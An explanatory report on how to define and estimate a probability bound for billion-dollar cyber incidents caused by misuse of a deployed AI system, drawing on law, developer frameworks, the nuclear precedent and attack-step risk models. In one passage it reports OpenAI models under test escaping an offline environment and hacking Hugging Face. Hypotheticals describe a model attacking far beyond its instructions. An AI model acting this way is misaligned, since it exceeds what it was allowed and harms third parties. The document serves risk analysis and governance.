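# Bounding the probability of serious cyber harm from misuse of a deployed AI system

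## What the claim means and the terms needed to read it

A developer about to release an AI system, or a regulator reviewing the release, may want an upper bound on the chance that someone uses the system for a disastrous cyberattack. Such a bound is a claim that the probability of harm above a threshold is no more than a stated percentage. For a hypothetical system S, the claim might be "the chance that, within 12 months of release, misuse of S causes a single cyber incident that does over $1 billion of damage and would not have happened without S is at most 1%".

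The $1 billion is the damage threshold, the loss above which an incident counts. An incident costing $900 million does not count, and one costing $50 billion counts the same as one costing $1.1 billion. A claim about physical harm would use a number of casualties instead. The 1% is a ceiling on the exceedance probability, the probability that at least one incident passes the damage threshold in the stated period.

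The claim therefore limits the probability of a single incident above the damage threshold, not the average damage. Imagine two other systems, again with made-up figures. Misuse of system A leads to 1,000 extra frauds a year at $1 million each, which costs $1 billion a year, but no single incident comes near the threshold. Misuse of system B does no damage in 199 years out of 200 and causes a $20 billion outage in the remaining one, an average of $100 million a year. Both systems meet the 1% bound (their exceedance probabilities are zero and 0.5%), though A costs ten times as much on average. B's damage has a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large losses make up much of the total. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) works towards a related claim, an X% probability of more than $Y in annual cyber damages. An annual total includes small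 losses, so system A would exceed $900 million every year.

Whether a model satisfies the bound depends partly on who can use it and how well their targets are protected, so the claim does not describe what the model can do. A model able to break into well-defended networks might satisfy the bound if only a few vetted security firms had access to it, while a much weaker model might not if anyone could use it to attack badly protected hospitals.

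### Misuse, safeguards and the baseline

Cyber misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to attack computers, networks or data. The person may want help with one step, such as finding a flaw in a program or writing a convincing fraudulent email, or may have the system carry out the whole intrusion. An AI agent that breaks into a network against its operator's wishes is a different hazard, and a bound on misuse does not cover it.

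In the example, S is a deployed system, meaning a model together with its tools and safeguards, as users reach it. Safeguards are measures meant to prevent misuse, including refusals by the model, classifiers (smaller programs that screen requests and answers), account checks, monitoring and limits on who gets access. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, runs on the user's own machine without the developer's safeguards, so a bound that depends on safeguards is of little use for such a model.

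Serious cyberattacks would happen without S. The baseline risk is the risk that would exist if nobody had released S, and the marginal risk is the risk with S released minus the baseline. Uplift is the increase in an attacker's reach, speed or chance of success that comes from using the system. The baseline includes the risk from every other AI tool on the market, so it changes over time. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, found that two recent open-weight models did about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A shorter gap lowers the marginal risk of a new closed system while the total risk rises, so a small marginal risk is not necessarily good news. Murray and colleagues use "baseline" for attackers who make little or no use of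 AI, so their uplift figures are measured against a different baseline from the one used here for S.

Incidents that "would not have happened without S" are those that S causes. The probability of such an incident is close to the marginal risk but not equal to it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the baseline chance of a $1 billion incident in the year is 50%, and that incidents caused by S arrive independently of the others with a chance of exactly 1%. The chance of at least one incident is then 1 − (0.50 × 0.99), or 50.5%. The marginal risk is half a percentage point, because half of the incidents caused by S fall in years that would have had a billion-dollar incident anyway. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, points out that the capability that lets an attacker find a flaw also lets a defender patch it first. Preventing incidents in this way widens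 the gap further, because it reduces the marginal risk but does not affect the claim in the example.

### Who the attackers are

Uplift depends on who receives it. The American research organisation RAND (2024) defined five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, for a study of how to protect AI models from theft. The scale also applies to misuse because it describes the attacker's resources and skill without specifying a target. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions, which are summarised below.

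| Level | People and time | Budget, up to | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, several days | $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | An individual professional hacker |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | A world-renowned criminal hacking group |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | A leading state-sponsored group |
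| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | $1 billion | A top-priority operation of one of the most capable states |

The levels apply to operations rather than organisations, so a criminal group capable of more is still working at OC2 when it launches an untargeted attack across the internet. Each level includes the capacities of those below it, and RAND treats the boundaries as points on a continuum. Unusually, OC3 also includes insiders, who have far less money and skill than a criminal syndicate but start with access.

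How much a system helps an attacker can range from a great deal to almost nothing, depending on where the attacker falls on the scale. A model may supply skills that an OC1 attacker lacks, while an OC5 operation already has those skills and may gain mainly speed. Most developers' frameworks concentrate on the low end, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, even though the most skilled and best-funded attackers may be capable of the greatest harm. With a threshold as high as $1 billion, those attackers could matter a good deal.

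### What "1%" can mean

Probability commonly means either an observed frequency or a degree of belief. An insurer that has followed 100,000 similar houses for a year and counted 200 fires can use that frequency to put the chance of a fire at 0.2%, and anyone can check the count. A degree of belief measures how strongly a person expects something, given the evidence they have. Someone whose degree of belief in an event is 1% would consider odds of 99 to 1 against it fair.

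The 1% in the example has to be a degree of belief, because System S will have only one first year and we can't repeat it to count how often S causes a billion-dollar incident. Releases of earlier systems are a poor substitute for repeated trials, because those models were weaker and attackers and defenders have changed their methods since. Murray and colleagues find too little data on harm traceable to AI to test their risk models, so they use structured estimates from experts instead.

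Evidence can still inform and test a degree of belief. A careful estimate starts from frequencies, such as counts of past attacks, success rates in tests and records of insured losses. A forecaster's accuracy can also be checked over time. If they assign a probability of 1% to each of a hundred unrelated claims, about one should come true. A single claim is much harder to check, because a first year without a disaster would be 99% likely if the true probability were 1%, and still 90% likely if it were 10%.

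### Capability thresholds and harm

Developers mostly do not state bounds of this kind. According to the Frontier Model Forum's survey of its members, developers' safety frameworks, the published documents that set out when a model needs more testing or stronger safeguards, mostly rely on capability thresholds for cyber risk. OpenAI's "Critical" level is a typical threshold. In the Forum's summary, a model can reach it by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

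How much harm follows once a model crosses that line still depends on how many people can access the model, what they want, whom they attack, how well the safeguards hold and how much damage a successful attack would do. Murray and colleagues' main complaint about the frameworks is that the thresholds measure a source of risk but leave out the behaviour of attackers, the choice of targets and the path from intrusion to damage. The frameworks' wording is also loose. Several depend on whether uplift is "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum concedes that developers have to judge for themselves what that means.

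The Forum favors capability thresholds for a practical reason. It concedes that risk thresholds measure the right thing, but argues that future risk is so complex and uncertain that developers can hardly apply them reliably, whereas they can at least test a model for a capability. This is a serious objection to any particular number, but it does less to show that developers can avoid estimating risk. A company that finds its model exceeds a capability threshold, adds safeguards and releases it has judged the remaining risk acceptable, and leaving its estimate of harm unstated does not make that estimate more accurate.

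Writing the estimate down is useful mostly because other people can then use it. A regulator can compare it with a limit, as aviation authorities do when they require that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. Reviewers who disagree about the total can find which input they disagree about. A developer can also use the number in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. All these uses require a risk model, an explicit account of how attackers, attempts, success and damage combine into the estimate.

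### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear regulators went through a similar change half a century ago, with difficulty. They had long argued from engineering that physical barriers would contain even a severe accident. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that it had begun a study of accident risk, and its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the final report in October 1975. The study, known as WASH-1400, traced sequences of failures from a first fault to a release of radioactivity and estimated their probabilities. According to the press release, a given person living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of being killed by a reactor accident.

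After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed a review group under Professor Harold Lewis. Hendrie (1979), then the NRC's chairman, passed the group's findings on to Congress with the commission's response. The group called the study a substantial advance and praised its general method. It could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed the margins of error were generally far too narrow. It blamed thin data, some doubtful statistics and the difficulty of quantifying common cause failures, in which one event disables several safety systems together. It also faulted the peer review and thought the executive summary gave readers misplaced confidence in the results.

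In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not consider the study's figure for the overall risk of a reactor accident reliable. In the same statement, it supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment, the general name for such methods. Staff could still use the estimates to compare designs, as long as they took the criticisms into account and did not base regulatory decisions mainly on the estimates.

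The NRC put draft safety goals out for comment in 1982 and issued its policy in 1986. In *SECY-89-102*, a memorandum to the agency's staff, Chilk (1990) conveyed the commission's view that a core damage probability below 1 in 10,000 per year of reactor operation was "a very useful subsidiary benchmark". Core damage means that the reactor's fuel overheats and breaks down. A fleet of 100 reactors at that level would average one such event per century. The commission still considered the results too uncertain to serve as a licensing requirement. By 1997, NRC staff were using the figure to screen proposed changes to existing plants (NRC, 1997).

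So people trusted the parts of the analysis well before they trusted the total, and the claim about S is a total. It is the sort of number that the NRC stopped endorsing in 1979, and less evidence supports it. Reactor analysts could collect failure records for pumps and valves, which, unlike attackers, do not change their behaviour when someone installs a new safety system. Common causes of failure are a concern here too, since one trick for getting past a refusal may also get past the classifier behind it.

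### Why the question is practical now

By late 2026 there was direct evidence that AI systems could carry out difficult cyberattacks, at least in tests. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, which has no deliberately planted way in, in every run they completed. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage this. The newer model's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. The conditions favoured the attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human team was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position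 than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. AISI regards the result as a lower bound on what the models can do. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) also mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

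A test of this kind bears on one part of the claim about S, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Murray and colleagues build their risk models from four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage from each success. For a deployed system it helps to separate out the effect of the safeguards, and a bound needs only the share of incidents above the threshold, not the full range of damage. The example therefore needs five quantities:

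1. Attackers: how many people or groups would try to use S in an attack during the 12 months.
2. Attempts: how many attacks each of them would launch in that time.
3. Added chance of success: how much the help of S, if the attacker gets it, raises the probability that an attempt succeeds. For an attempt that nobody would have made without S, the whole chance of success is added.
4. Share of misuse that survives safeguards: the fraction of attempts in which the attacker gets that help in spite of the refusals, account checks and monitoring.
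5. Share of incidents above the threshold: the fraction of the resulting successful attacks that cause more than $1 billion of damage.

An analyst would estimate these five quantities separately for each OC level, multiply them together within each level, and add the products across levels. If each quantity is averaged over only the cases that remain after applying the earlier ones, the sum is the expected number of billion-dollar incidents that S causes in the year. The probability of at least one such incident is never greater than this expected number, so a sum of 0.01 or less is enough to support the claim if the estimates are sound.

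## Writing the claim so that it can be checked

The one-sentence claim about System S is vague enough that two reviewers could both accept it and then disagree a year later about whether a particular attack violated it. The developer has to define the claim's scope before release, because afterwards everyone can see which interpretation favours whom.

### The system and its users

A bound should specify who can use the model and how, as well as the model's name, because access can change after release. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its access tier for authorised security work. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, OpenAI planned to extend access to all approved Daybreak Red customers within weeks. A bound calculated for the first group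 would soon have been out of date. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most severe risks, requires a new assessment if OpenAI changes how people can use a model, for instance by letting them retrain it or download its weights (its parameters), and the earlier assessment no longer fits. A bound should likewise lapse when access changes in a way that its original assessment doesn't cover.

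A developer with several access tiers can make one claim for all of them or one for each. Separate claims fit the evidence better, since safeguards differ between tiers, but the bounds add up, so three tiers that each meet a 1% bound may together carry a risk of up to 3%. A claim about the public tier alone is of little use if the dangerous features are in the vetted one. To keep the example simple, System S has a single tier. Anyone who registers can use it through a website or a programming interface, and the developer does not release the weights.

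The claim also needs a rule about whose misuse counts. Counting only registered customers would leave out anyone using a stolen or resold account, as a careful criminal might, and counting only unskilled attackers might leave out most of the risk. SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, exempts lawful activity of the federal government (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), although the victims of that activity suffer the same damage. For S, misuse by anyone who reaches the system counts, including states. An attack is any intrusion or disruption that the owner of the computers has not permitted, so a security firm's test of a client's network at the client's request does not count.

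### One incident and what it costs

A hypothetical ransomware case shows how much the next few choices matter. A criminal group finds a flaw in an online payroll service and exploits it to encrypt the files of 400 companies that use the service. The companies spend $250 million on ransoms and repairs and lose $550 million in sales while their systems are down. Their customers and suppliers lose another $800 million.

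If each victim counts as a separate incident, the average loss to a victim company is $2 million and the claim is almost impossible to falsify. Counting everything one group does in a year as a single incident makes the claim close to one about total annual losses. An annual total has the advantage of including large numbers of small frauds, but it requires different evidence. SB 53 refers to harm "arising from a single incident" and does not define the phrase. A workable definition for S is that losses belong to one incident if they come from the same attacker and the same point of entry, or from the same self-spreading program. Under this definition, the payroll attack is one incident.

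The attack passes $1 billion only if the claim counts knock-on losses, meaning those of the victims' customers and suppliers. Direct losses come to $250 million, the victims' lost sales bring the total to $800 million, and knock-on losses bring it to $1.6 billion. Direct losses are the easiest to document, from invoices and insurance claims, and knock-on losses are the hardest. But people most fear attacks on services that many businesses share, and a claim without knock-on losses would miss much of the cost of those attacks. The claim for S includes all three kinds of loss. It leaves out falls in share prices, which mostly reflect losses already counted.

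The legal wording is less clear. SB 53 covers "damage to, or loss of, property", where property may be tangible or intangible, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether this includes lost sales. An earlier draft, as summarised by a California Assembly committee, referred to "damage to rights in money or property" and set the casualty figure at 100 people instead of 50. OpenAI's framework uses "economic damage", which plainly includes lost sales.

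A dollar threshold does not count deaths or injuries. An attack that shut down hospital systems and killed 60 patients might cost only $200 million, and the claim about S would not cover it. One remedy is a threshold like California's, which can be met by either a casualty figure or a dollar figure. Another is to convert deaths into dollars, but reviewers would then argue about the dollar value of a life instead of the risk. Casualties are also hard to count, because investigators may be unable to tell which patients would have survived if the computers had been working. The example uses only dollars and leaves deaths and injuries to a separate bound.

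The claim also has to state the period its probability covers. A 1% bound on each month allows about 11% over a year. An attacker might get help from S in the eleventh month, break in during the twelfth and set off the ransomware in the fourteenth, so the claim has to specify which of these dates must fall within the period. For S, this is the date of the first unauthorised access, and losses count if they occur within the following 12 months.

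### Severity thresholds in law and company policy

Thresholds for serious harm are set on two very different scales. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same figures (quoted by the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, though OpenAI says its safeguards also address many lesser harms. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, so its figures may change.

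OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with both California's SB 53 and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. It covers four kinds of "systemic risk", including cyber offence, and uses a figure of $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths. That figure leaves out serious injuries, which SB 53 counts. OpenAI's description of its risk assessment does not attribute a separate damage figure or probability limit to the EU Code.

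| Text | People | Money | Standard for the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion of property damage or loss | "Foreseeable and material" |
| RAISE Act, amended | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion of property damage or loss | "Foreseeable and material" |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it |
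| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 killed | $1 billion of property damage or loss | Within "acceptable levels" |

None of these four standards includes a probability. OpenAI states in its Frontier Governance Framework that it estimates the severity and probability of cyber harm, but it gives neither the estimates nor a ceiling for them. Its decisions depend on capability levels, such as the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its Astra model reached that level in September 2026.

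Anthropic's position on cyber is harder to establish. The version history of its main policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, runs to version 3.3 in May (Anthropic, 2026). It mentions thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for automated AI research, but none for cyberattacks. This suggests that the policy has no cyber threshold but does not establish it, because a change log may omit parts of a policy. The history also describes Risk Reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but gives no limit for that risk. Anthropic does treat cyber offence as a catastrophic risk elsewhere. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, published to meet SB 53, includes cyber offence, and *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists it among four risks that the company wants legislation to address.

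OpenAI's higher dollar threshold is at least a hundred times California's, but it is for economic damage, while California's is for property damage. If only the $250 million of direct losses in the payroll case is property damage, a similar attack would need to do $6.4 billion of economic damage to reach California's $1 billion threshold. The gap between the two thresholds would then be much narrower, though still large.

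The lower threshold is more useful for a bound. Any incident above $100 billion is also above $1 billion, so a 1% bound at $1 billion also holds at $100 billion, but not the reverse. Smaller incidents are also less rare, so an analyst has more data to estimate from. The higher threshold focuses attention on the worst outcomes, but a 1% limit would be too lax there, so the percentage should be lowered when the threshold is raised. A 1% chance of a $200 billion loss is an expected loss of $2 billion, compared with $10 million for a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss.

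SB 53 also requires the damage to come from an incident in which a model does one of a few listed things. A cyberattack is on the list only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In the payroll attack, people chose the target and launched the ransomware, so it would probably fall outside the definition, whatever it cost. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is broader, since its cyber category includes making attacks easier for malicious people. A developer that analysed only what SB 53's definition covers would leave out much of what the claim about S is meant to limit.

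### Three ways to attribute an attack

Suppose that investigators recover the payroll attackers' records. The group used S to find the flaw and to write the code that exploited it. It also had an open-weight model that would have found a less useful flaw, and the investigators estimate that an attack through that flaw would have cost $700 million. (These details are invented too.)

In ordinary speech, "caused by" refers to the main cause, and most people would say the criminals were the main cause of this attack. On that reading, the attack does not count toward the bound. Hardly any misuse would count, because misuse always involves a person who decides to attack, so a developer could meet the bound without any safeguards.

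The wording "would not have happened without" leads to a different answer. The claim about S covers only incidents above $1 billion, and this one counts because it would have stopped at $700 million without S. It would not count under a claim about attacks in general, since the group would have attacked anyway. The larger attack can enter the arithmetic as an attempt that nobody would have made without S. If the fallback attack had been likely to cost $1.3 billion, the incident would not count, even though S supplied the exploit and added $300 million to the damage.

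Under "materially contributed to", the attack counts in both versions. Both state laws use this test, and California's SB 53 does not define it. SB 53 excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form, but only if it comes from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't use that exclusion by pointing to a rival's model, whereas under "would not have happened without", the attack may not count if the rival's model would have given the same help. New York's original bill was narrower because it required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Read literally, that would exclude a disaster that everyone agreed had a 1% chance of happening.

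Of the three, "would not have happened without" fits a release decision best, because it isolates what the release changes. But it can leave an incident that counts against no developer. If the payroll attackers had used both S and a rival system, and either would have been enough, removing either one alone would not have prevented the incident. Both developers could then truthfully report that their bounds had held. This could become common as open-weight models catch up with closed ones.

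Nobody can observe what would have happened without S, but reviewers can find evidence in a log that S wrote an exploit. S must have contributed materially to any incident that would not have happened without it, so the looser test of material contribution covers every such incident. A developer who can show a 1% bound on material contributions has therefore also shown the bound in the example. Few developers of a widely used system are likely to manage this, because attackers may use such a system somewhere in a large attack even when they don't need it.

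### Absolute, marginal and comparative claims

An absolute claim would bound the probability of any billion-dollar cyber incident in the year, whoever caused it. With the invented baseline of 50%, an absolute bound of 1% is false before the developer releases anything, and no safeguard on S can make it true. The developer could raise the bound to 51%, but an error of a few percentage points in the baseline would then outweigh anything S contributed.

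A marginal claim bounds the difference that S makes to the overall chance. It fairly credits S for attacks that defenders prevent with its help, but it also makes the same system look safer as the world gets more dangerous. If the invented baseline were 90% instead of 50%, the marginal risk of S would fall from 0.5 to 0.1 percentage points. The claim about S avoids this by bounding the chance of an incident that would not have happened without S, whatever else happens that year.

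Developers may prefer a comparative claim, that S is no more dangerous than models people can already use. This needs less evidence, since a tester can run two models side by side, but it doesn't show that S is safe, because both models could be dangerous. The result also depends on the baseline. To decide which capabilities to track, OpenAI asks in its Preparedness Framework whether an outcome was achievable with existing tools, "e.g., available as of 2021". Nearly all the help an attacker gets from S is new by that standard, but very little of it may be new compared with what last month's models offered.

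The same framework allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably capable model without similar protection. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. Even with these constraints, the reference point moves, because the next company can compare itself with OpenAI's new level. Numerical bounds on each system do not stop risk from accumulating this way either. If 20 developers each release a system with an independent 1% chance of causing a billion-dollar incident, the chance of at least one is about 18%.

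### Stolen weights, copies and agents that nobody told to attack

The example claim about S excludes theft of the model's weights. A thief who copies the weights and runs them on private machines is misusing the model but not the deployed system, because none of the developer's safeguards are present. Someone could also steal the weights even if the developer never released S, and the relevant evidence concerns the security of data centres. SB 53 is broader. It covers risks from a model's "storage" as well as its deployment, and its list of reportable incidents includes unauthorised access to weights that results in death or bodily injury. Excluding theft omits a route that safeguards do not block and that would suit the best-resourced attackers, at OC4 and OC5, so anyone who wants the total risk from S has to add a separate estimate for it.

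Distillation means training a second model on the answers of a first, so that it acquires some of the first's abilities. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, it reported a rise in attempts by groups to distill its models, according to NDTV. An attacker who uses a distilled copy is misusing the copy, and the example excludes that too. This exclusion is harder to defend than the one for theft, because outsiders can collect S's answers only once they have access to S. Excluding distilled copies narrows the claim from the consequences of releasing S to the consequences of people using S directly. The comparison must also exclude copies. If the payroll group's fallback had been a model distilled from S, it would not have existed without S, so the developer could not use it as an excuse.

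A developer who publishes only a bound on misuse has not limited the chance that S does a billion dollars of damage unprompted. In July 2026 OpenAI models under test broke out of an offline environment, connected to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes OpenAI describing such behaviour as "dangerous actions that no human directed". This was not misuse, and the models were not deployed at the time, though someone may still be responsible. California's attorney general alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of how OpenAI tested its models, and he has sued for public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also refers to 80 known incidents. A bound on misuse could still be correct after any number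 of such incidents.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework likewise separates safeguards against malicious users from safeguards against a misaligned model, which acts against its developer's intentions. Real cases may be harder to separate. If a criminal tells S to rob one company and S goes on to disable a thousand others, all the damage should count as misuse, because a person intended an attack. If a company asks S to test its own network and S breaks into a supplier's, the damage should count as misalignment, because nobody intended an attack. Doubtful cases should count as misuse, since otherwise the developer could defend its bound by blaming S.

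### Who decides whether an event counts

Under SB 53, the developer first decides whether an incident must be reported. It must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and the Office reviews the report. From 2027 the Office will publish anonymised summaries each year, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's Department of Financial Services may pass incident reports on.

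The developer holds the usage logs, so nobody can judge well whether an incident qualifies without its cooperation, but it also has the most to lose from a finding that the bound failed. A regulator is more independent but may lack the staff. For S, the developer and the regulator appoint three outside investigators before release and give them access to the logs. The panel decides whether each incident qualifies on the balance of probabilities. In many attacks, it may find no evidence of which AI tools the attackers used. If unproven cases did not count, a developer would benefit from keeping poor logs, so the panel publishes a list of unresolved incidents with its estimate of the chance that each one qualifies.

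### The claim in full

With every choice filled in, all of them invented for the example, the claim becomes:

> There is at most a 1% chance that misuse of System S causes at least one cyber incident that begins within 12 months of release, does more than $1 billion of damage, and would not have happened without S.

The following terms are part of the claim:

1. System S is the version open to any registered user through the developer's website and programming interface, with the safeguards in place at release. The claim lapses if the developer significantly changes the model, its tools, its safeguards or who can use it.
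2. Misuse means that any person, group or state, with or without a valid account, uses S to help attack computers, networks or data without the owner's permission. Doubtful cases count as misuse.
3. Losses belong to a single incident if they come from the same attacker and the same point of entry, or from the same self-spreading program. The incident begins with the first unauthorised access.
4. Damage is the sum of direct losses, lost business and knock-on losses to others within 12 months of that first access, anywhere in the world, in US dollars at release-date prices. It excludes falls in share prices and puts no price on deaths or injuries.
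5. An incident "would not have happened without S" if, had the developer never released S, the attack would probably not have taken place or would have done $1 billion of damage or less. The comparison includes other AI tools available at the time of the attack, but not copies of S.
6. The panel of three outside investigators decides whether an incident counts, on the balance of probabilities, and lists the incidents it cannot resolve.
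7. The 1% does not cover stolen weights, models distilled from S, attacks that S carries out without any person intending one, or harm to people. The developer publishes a separate estimate for each.

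## Modelling the path from attackers to incidents

A risk model breaks the claim about S into smaller questions that have at least some evidence behind them, such as how many gangs carry out ransomware attacks and how often they get past a victim's defences. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, was one of the first attempts to build such models for AI-assisted attacks. It presents nine models and estimates how much AI changes each one.

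### From scenarios to a count

Attackers range from fraudsters who send false invoices to state agencies that plan blackouts, so an analyst starts by listing scenarios, each a combination of attacker, target and method. Murray and colleagues took their attackers from RAND's OC scale and grouped their targets using British and American lists of critical sectors. This produced far too many combinations. They narrowed them to nine scenarios by favouring attacks with a long record and dropping unrealistic cases, near duplicates, and cases in which they expected AI to help very little.

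| Attacker | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Small firms and regional banks | Phishing, then altering a genuine invoice |
| OC2 | Clinics, law firms, schools | Logging in with bought passwords, stealing data, extortion |
| OC2 | Small and medium-sized firms | Emailing password-stealing software, then selling the access |
| OC3 | Banks, retailers, telecoms firms | Flooding services with traffic |
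| OC3 | Small and medium-sized firms | Ransomware |
| OC3 | Large companies | Ransomware |
| OC4 | A regional electricity utility | Sabotage of control systems |
| OC4 | A multi-state electricity utility | Sabotage of control systems |
| OC5 | A large weapons contractor | Espionage with malware that rewrites itself |

For each scenario, the analyst multiplies three numbers and then adds up the results:

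> expected incidents per year = sum over scenarios of (attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success)

For the claim about S, the last factor is the added chance of success. An attempt counts as a success here if it does more than $10 million of damage, since incidents of that size are common enough to provide some data. Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 groups would use S for attacks during the year, that each would make 5 attempts, and that S would raise the chance of success by 1 percentage point. The groups would make 1,000 attempts, which gives 10 extra incidents a year above $10 million. This count assumes unrestricted access to S, with no refusals or account checks. Most of the ten incidents would probably cost far less than $1 billion.

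The number of attempts and the chance of success must use the same definition of an attempt. One source that Murray and colleagues consulted reports 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. That is about 160,000 for each of the roughly 3,000 people they think carry out ransomware attacks, so the source probably counts every email or automated scan. Murray and colleagues count an attempt only when a gang launches an exploit at a particular company, and they estimate about 200 a year for a gang of ten. An analyst who multiplied the success rate of these targeted attempts by a count of emails would vastly overestimate the number of incidents.

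### Breaking an attack into steps

Few people have a well-founded opinion on the overall chance that a ransomware attack succeeds, but security specialists know something about its parts. The study takes these parts from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 "tactics", such as getting in, gaining administrator rights and spreading to other machines. A tactic becomes a step in the model only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. Evading antivirus software, for example, matters throughout an attack, but it already affects the chance that malicious code runs, so a separate step would count the same obstacle twice.

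The chance of success is then a product in which each step is conditional on the one before:

> P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given step 2) × …

The conditions matter because attackers who succeed at one step also tend to succeed at others. If two steps each succeed half the time but always succeed or fail together, the chance of completing both is 50%, while multiplying the two unconditional probabilities gives 25%. Such an underestimate could make a claimed upper bound too low. If an attacker can attempt a step by two independent methods, with success probabilities a and b, the probability of completing the step is a + b − ab.

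To model ransomware attacks on smaller companies, Murray and colleagues start with about 700 affiliates, the gangs and individuals who carry out attacks using ransomware rented from a larger criminal operator. They assume that 200 of these are ten-person OC3 groups. They keep the 40% of those groups that target companies of the right size, then the 40% of the remainder that both steal and encrypt data, then the 29% of the remainder that get in through a software flaw. This leaves about 10 groups (range 1 to 40), each making about 200 attempts a year (range 75 to 500).

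Without AI, the model's most likely values are a 60% chance of getting in, a 50% chance of running malicious code, a 70% chance of gaining administrator rights, and so on through nine uncertain steps. Multiplied together, these give an attack a 6.4% chance of success. The model then has 10 × 200 × 0.064, or 128, successful attacks a year. At about $0.8 million each in ransom and recovery costs, the total damage is $102 million a year.

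Modelling an attack as a series of steps also limits the estimated effect of AI help with any single step. If AI made the gang certain to get in, its chance of success would rise only from 6.4% to 10.7%, because it must still complete every other step. Some researchers would still rather ask experts to estimate the overall probability directly.

The data behind these inputs is thin, especially for failed attacks, which neither criminals nor victims publicise. One of the study's estimates of the number of attempts starts from records suggesting three or four successful attacks per gang member per year. Dividing by an assumed success rate of about 10% gives 350 attempts a year for a gang of ten, while the model's own rate of 6.4% would give about 550. The records are fairly informative about the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate, but not very informative about either one separately,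 so an analyst who revises one should also revise the other.

Murray and colleagues check the result against an outside total. Scaled up to all affiliates, their model gives about $600 million a year in ransom payments. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, put the worldwide figure for 2024 at $813 million. That is close for a model built from so many guesses, but the comparison tests only the baseline.

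### Adding AI to the models

To measure the effect of AI, the study had experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had a model able to solve certain problems from two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 exercises from hacking competitions, which the study ranks by how long the fastest human team needed. BountyBench uses real flaws that companies paid people for reporting. An analyst can then score a new AI model on the benchmarks and use the experts' estimates to work out the risk without consulting them again.

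The study compares two levels of AI. One is the best available in late 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the 37 Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran and OpenAI's o3 solved 12.5% of BountyBench. The other is a hypothetical AI that reliably solves every task in both benchmarks. The benchmarks fit some steps badly. For example, neither tests ransom negotiation, so the team used Cybench for that step because it includes cryptography.

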